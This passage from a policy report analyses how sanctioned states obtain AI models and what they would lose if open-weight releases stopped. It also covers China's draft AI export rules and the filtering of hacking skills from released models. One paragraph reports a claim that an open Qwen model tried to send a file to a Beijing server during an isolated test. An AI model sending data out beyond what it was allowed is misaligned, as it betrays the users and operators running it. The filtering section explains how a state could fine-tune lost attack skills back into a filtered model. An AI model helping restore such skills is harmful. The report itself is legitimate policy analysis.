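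| Paid Chinese service | Low for each task | Close to the best open models | Poor, and the operator may pass requests on | Easily for the operator, less so for Washington | A Russian case involving defence-linked data |
| Rented foreign chips | About $900 a day for eight H200s | That of the best open model the server can hold | Moderate | Easily, but the user can move the model | A Russian drone team; only warnings about North Korea |
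| Distillation | About $50,000 for a million answers, plus a base model and chips | Better than the base model, usually below the teacher | Poor while collecting from a closed model, good afterwards | Easily during collection, not afterwards | The 2026 accusations name only Chinese companies |
| Stolen weights | Potentially millions of dollars, plus servers | Highest at first, then overtaken | Good if nobody notices the theft | Not at all once copied | North Korean job-seeking at AI firms and the Axios compromise, neither a theft of weights |
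| Open weights | Free files, plus anything from one gaming card to several servers | About three months behind on large servers, more on small machines | Good | Not at all for existing copies, but developers can stop new releases | Russian and Persian models, and Kimsuky's local tools |

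## Testing what would change if open releases stopped

Comparing the routes to a good model shows what a country could switch to, but not how much worse off it would be afterwards. To estimate that, an analyst can suppose that open releases stop and work out what each country could still do. Three scenarios are useful, each harsher than the one before:

- American halt: US developers publish no new weights.
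- Joint halt: Chinese developers stop as well.
- Full cutoff: in addition to the joint halt, nobody in the three countries can reach a foreign closed service.

In every scenario, developers elsewhere carry on publishing, including Mistral in France and Sber in Russia.

### Why a halt freezes ability instead of removing it

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button". A downloaded file doesn't expire or need its developer's permission to run. If the US government ended the exemption that keeps published weights outside its export rules, American websites would have to take files down, but the copies in Tehran and Moscow would still work. Copies are also cheap to keep. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so a ministry could store ten models of that size on one large hard drive.

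If open releases stopped, a country would keep only the models that somebody had already copied, though a friendly government could supply the rest. Its engineers could still get more out of an old model by fine-tuning it, writing better software around it or running it on more chips. But a model trained in 2026 would have no information about software written in 2028 unless the user supplied the manual.

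If open releases stopped and closed models kept improving at the same pace, today's gap of about three months between open and closed models would grow to 15 months after one year and 39 months after three. On tests with private questions, the gap of eight to ten months would grow to 44 to 46 months after three years.

Losing new open releases would also limit what users could do with a fixed stock of chips. If models became three times as efficient each year, someone who could still upgrade would get 27 times as many answers from the same chips after three years.

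If open releases stopped, the effect would depend on the task. A model already released would keep nearly all its value for paperwork, since a stolen letter will be no harder to translate in 2029. It would lose more of its value for hacking, because defenders with newer models will find and fix many of the flaws it could have exploited.

### What each country would lose

In the table, the "at once" column rests on documented use. The other two columns are judgements.

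| Country and scenario | At once | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, American halt | Nothing | Almost nothing | Little |
| Russia, joint halt | Nothing | New foreign base models for T-Bank, MTS and others | Quality and money, as developers fall back on Russian base models |
| Russia, full cutoff | Claude and ChatGPT for hackers, propagandists and drone programmers | Ground in automated hacking | Much more ground in hacking, some in programming |
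| Iran, American halt | Nothing | Some work, to redo Persian fine-tuning on Chinese models | Little |
| Iran, joint halt | Nothing | Most of a year's progress | Most of three years' progress, unless Russian or French models fill the gap |
| Iran, full cutoff | Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude for hackers and propagandists | Speed in most operations | Any prospect of keeping up in automated hacking |
| North Korea, American halt | Nothing | Little | Little |
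| North Korea, joint halt | Nothing | Better small models for its old cards | The same, unless others publish small models |
| North Korea, full cutoff | AI help for hackers and remote IT workers | Some IT jobs and their income | More of both, as old models become less useful |

If American companies stopped releasing open models, little would change because Chinese models could replace theirs. On Yandex's cloud, Qwen and DeepSeek already process more than four times as many tokens as OpenAI's open model. Persian developers who built on Meta's Llama could switch to Qwen, which also handles Persian well. Users with a single eight-chip server would be the most likely to notice, because it can hold Amazon's Ergo but not Kimi.

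A joint halt would affect Russian companies differently. Without new versions of Qwen, T-Bank's T-pro would improve little. Yandex might need ten times as long to train a model from scratch that matches its Qwen-based one, but it already has a smaller base model of its own. T-Bank could build on Yandex's smaller model or on GigaChat, since both have published weights. Russia would therefore have worse models and lose money, but its AI industry would still function.

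Sber would lose something too, because it has borrowed designs from DeepSeek. Chinese companies could keep publishing papers without releasing weights, but a company that closes its models has less reason to explain how they work.

Iran has far fewer resources for replacing open models. With 200 A100s, it would need about four and a half years to repeat the pretraining of Qwen-2.5-32B, a model from 2024. The 400 to 500 top GPUs that its National Development Fund grant could buy would do it in about seven to eight months. Three years might therefore be enough to build a useful model, but not to keep up.

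Iran's best option would probably be to download GigaChat 4, which fits on one eight-chip server. Sber, a Russian state bank, built the model for Russian, so its Persian may be poor. Iran would also be relying on Sber instead of Chinese developers.

For North Korea, a joint halt would end most of the yearly improvement in the small models that its gaming cards can run. But small models are the easiest to replace, because a single Russian or French company with 1,000 H100s could train one in about a week and keep North Korea supplied.

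Only the full cutoff would cause serious immediate losses, and those would come from losing access to closed services. Some of the North Korean IT workers who rely on Claude would presumably lose their jobs. This scenario is a test rather than a forecast, because VPNs and resellers make a complete cutoff very hard to achieve.

Open-weight models that had already been released would reduce the effect of a stop. One of those IT workers could run the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on a desktop computer without a GPU. It would be less useful for programming than Claude, but far better than no help.

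Running only one scenario can make this test misleading, because many users can switch between open models and closed services. They can move to closed services if open releases stop, and move back if the services close while open releases continue. Each loss therefore looks small alone, and an analyst who considers them separately could conclude that neither matters.

### How much of the supply is Chinese

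Comparing an American halt with a joint halt shows how much depends on Chinese developers. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and American developers for 15.8 per cent. But it also reports that 63 per cent of the new adapted models published there in September 2025 were based on Chinese models.

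The Chinese lead was clearest among the strongest models. In December 2025, 22 open releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open release on Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers. Ergo has since improved the American position, though Kimi was still ahead of Ergo a year later.

A sanctioned country that relies on new open-weight models therefore relies largely on decisions made in Hangzhou and Beijing. On November 16, 2026, Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, and kept the weights closed. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. But according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), only one model in the Max line had ever been open, Qwen3.8-Max in August. Alibaba was returning to its usual practice for that line.

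The immediate loss to outsiders was also modest. Qwen4-Max came first on only four of the 16 tests that Alibaba published. Stan notes that it scored 48.5 on a test of command-line work, well behind Kimi K3.1's 67.2. The small and medium-sized Qwen4 models will still be open, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*. T-Bank and Iranian developers have used models of those sizes, and North Korea's known hardware could run nothing larger.

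A Russian company can still try to rent Qwen4-Max. Summarising 10,000 documents of 3,000 tokens each would cost about $54 at Alibaba's prices. But Alibaba could read the documents and close the account, so the company would be replacing a private copy with a service that depends on Chinese goodwill.

Other Chinese developers are still releasing their best models openly. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, less than two weeks before Alibaba's launch.

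### What Beijing has decided so far

Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government could stop these releases "through legal or other means". It has not done so, which suggests that it finds the risk acceptable. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and influence abroad, and put pressure on American rivals' prices. A company short of chips also benefits when users run its model on their own machines. President Xi Jinping endorsed open source in a July 2026 speech, but also called for security and control.

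That month, officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On October 16, China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), proposed draft rules that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. It required exporters to register transfers of these technologies immediately, and took comments until November 15.

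The draft is fairly lenient toward open releases. Xinhua reports that developers who publish a listed technology as open source would get an automatic licence, and that technology already public would be exempt. Selling access through an API would not count as exporting technology.

The proposed thresholds would still cover the models that matter most. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) lists them as 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Its source is a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its successors would probably need a licence, even if it were granted automatically. The same account says DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed registration and may release models openly.

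Beijing could tighten the licensing system later without writing a new law. Meinhardt and colleagues think a major AI incident or a threat to national security could lead Beijing to restrict open models quickly. Webster considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a plausible trigger. If North Korean hackers used a Chinese model to attack a Chinese bank, for example, they could endanger their own supply of Chinese models.

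Beijing might also restrict open releases without stopping them. The ministry plans to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, according to its published answers to journalists. Chinese companies could then keep their best models closed and publish older ones, so a sanctioned country would still receive improvements, but later.

Closed models would also let Beijing choose who benefits. Anyone can download published weights, but under the draft a company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers. Beijing could allow an installation in Moscow but not in Pyongyang. Russia might therefore cope with a joint halt better than the table suggests, though it would become more politically dependent on China.

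Relying on a Chinese model can also create a security risk. Stan reports that the Canadian AI company Cohere said an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Cohere competes with Alibaba, which develops Qwen, and one test doesn't establish a motive. An intelligence service can avoid the problem by running the model on a network with no outside connection.

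### The case for restricting the most capable releases

Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish an advanced model only when credible evidence shows they can manage its risks, and to match its openness to its demonstrated safety. They argue mainly that publication is irreversible, so if governments wait for proof of serious harm, the dangerous model will already have spread widely.

The argument is about misuse in general, but it is stronger for sanctioned states, because open releases let them skip the stage of training that chip controls are meant to obstruct.

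One objection is that American restrictions alone would achieve little, as the American halt shows. Özcan and colleagues partly answer it by calling for common standards and cooperation between national safety institutes. The United States and China do have some common ground. China's draft rules would ban exports of technology for generating malware automatically and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September. None of this commits either government to withholding weights.

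A rule limited to the largest models would also have no effect on North Korea, which has no known hardware that could run them. Supporters can reply that the most ambitious automated hacking needs large models, and that Russia and perhaps Iran have servers that can run them. But small models keep catching up, so withholding only the largest ones might delay someone with a top gaming graphics card by about a year.

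### The case for continuing to publish

Nvidia, Microsoft and the other companies that defended open weights in July 2026 hold this position, and Hedlin wants the United States to lead in such models. Their best reply to the sanctions argument is that limiting American open releases would barely hinder Russia, Iran and North Korea while Chinese models remain free.

Supporters of open release also point to its benefits for poorer countries. Meinhardt and colleagues describe how cheap, adaptable models help organisations that can't train their own, especially in low- and middle-income countries. These organisations may care more about affording a model that is good enough than about having the best one.

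However, if Qwen could replace Llama for the Iranian state, it could also replace Llama for a hospital in Kenya, so an American halt would do little harm to poorer countries either. The remaining argument is mostly about influence, namely whether the world builds on American or Chinese models, and whose safety practices and political restrictions come with them. A joint halt, by contrast, would hurt both the hospital and the Iranian state.

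Dissidents have a stronger claim to open weights than most other users. An activist with a small model on a laptop can translate documents or draft a statement during an internet shutdown, and no company will have a record of it.

Critics can object that the state gains more from open models than dissidents do, because it has the servers. Webster's analysis of China supports this objection. Officials there have little reason to fear that open models will help dissidents organise, because the authorities monitor the platforms people would have to use, and running the most capable models can require hardware worth millions of dollars. Much the same is true in Iran, and even more so in North Korea. Open models can protect a dissident's privacy, but they are unlikely to change the balance of power between dissidents and the state.

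### Publishing models with dangerous knowledge removed

As a middle course, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

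The best argument for this approach is that ordinary users lose little. Kimi K3.1 Pro still leads the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index. Alibaba took a similar step with Qwen4-Max, removing data that would improve attack skills but keeping material on defensive tasks such as finding and fixing flaws. Alibaba kept that model closed, so it can also watch for misuse, which Moonshot can't do with downloaded copies.

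The removal denies a state little. The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but it still improved on its predecessor by 48 percentage points, compared with the 57.5 points the unfiltered version would have gained. A hacker can also try again. If attempts were independent, a hacker with an 81 per cent chance on each would succeed within two tries 96 per cent of the time. In practice the figure would be lower, because the model can't do some tasks however often it tries. The loss would matter more if those tasks were the most dangerous ones, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected systems, but no one can tell that from a single score.

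Filtering also leaves most of the underlying skill in place, because a model that can understand and repair a large program has much of what it needs to break into one. Developers can't remove that ability without ruining the model for programmers.

A state can fine-tune a filtered model to restore some of the missing knowledge. Russia's intelligence services could use their own malware and years of records from past operations as training examples, and Russia has the servers to fine-tune a model of Kimi's size. Iran might be able to do this if one institution pooled enough chips. North Korea has skilled hackers but no known hardware that could hold Kimi, filtered or not. Filtering is therefore likely to hinder amateur criminals, who lack both the examples and the servers, much more than it hinders Russia.
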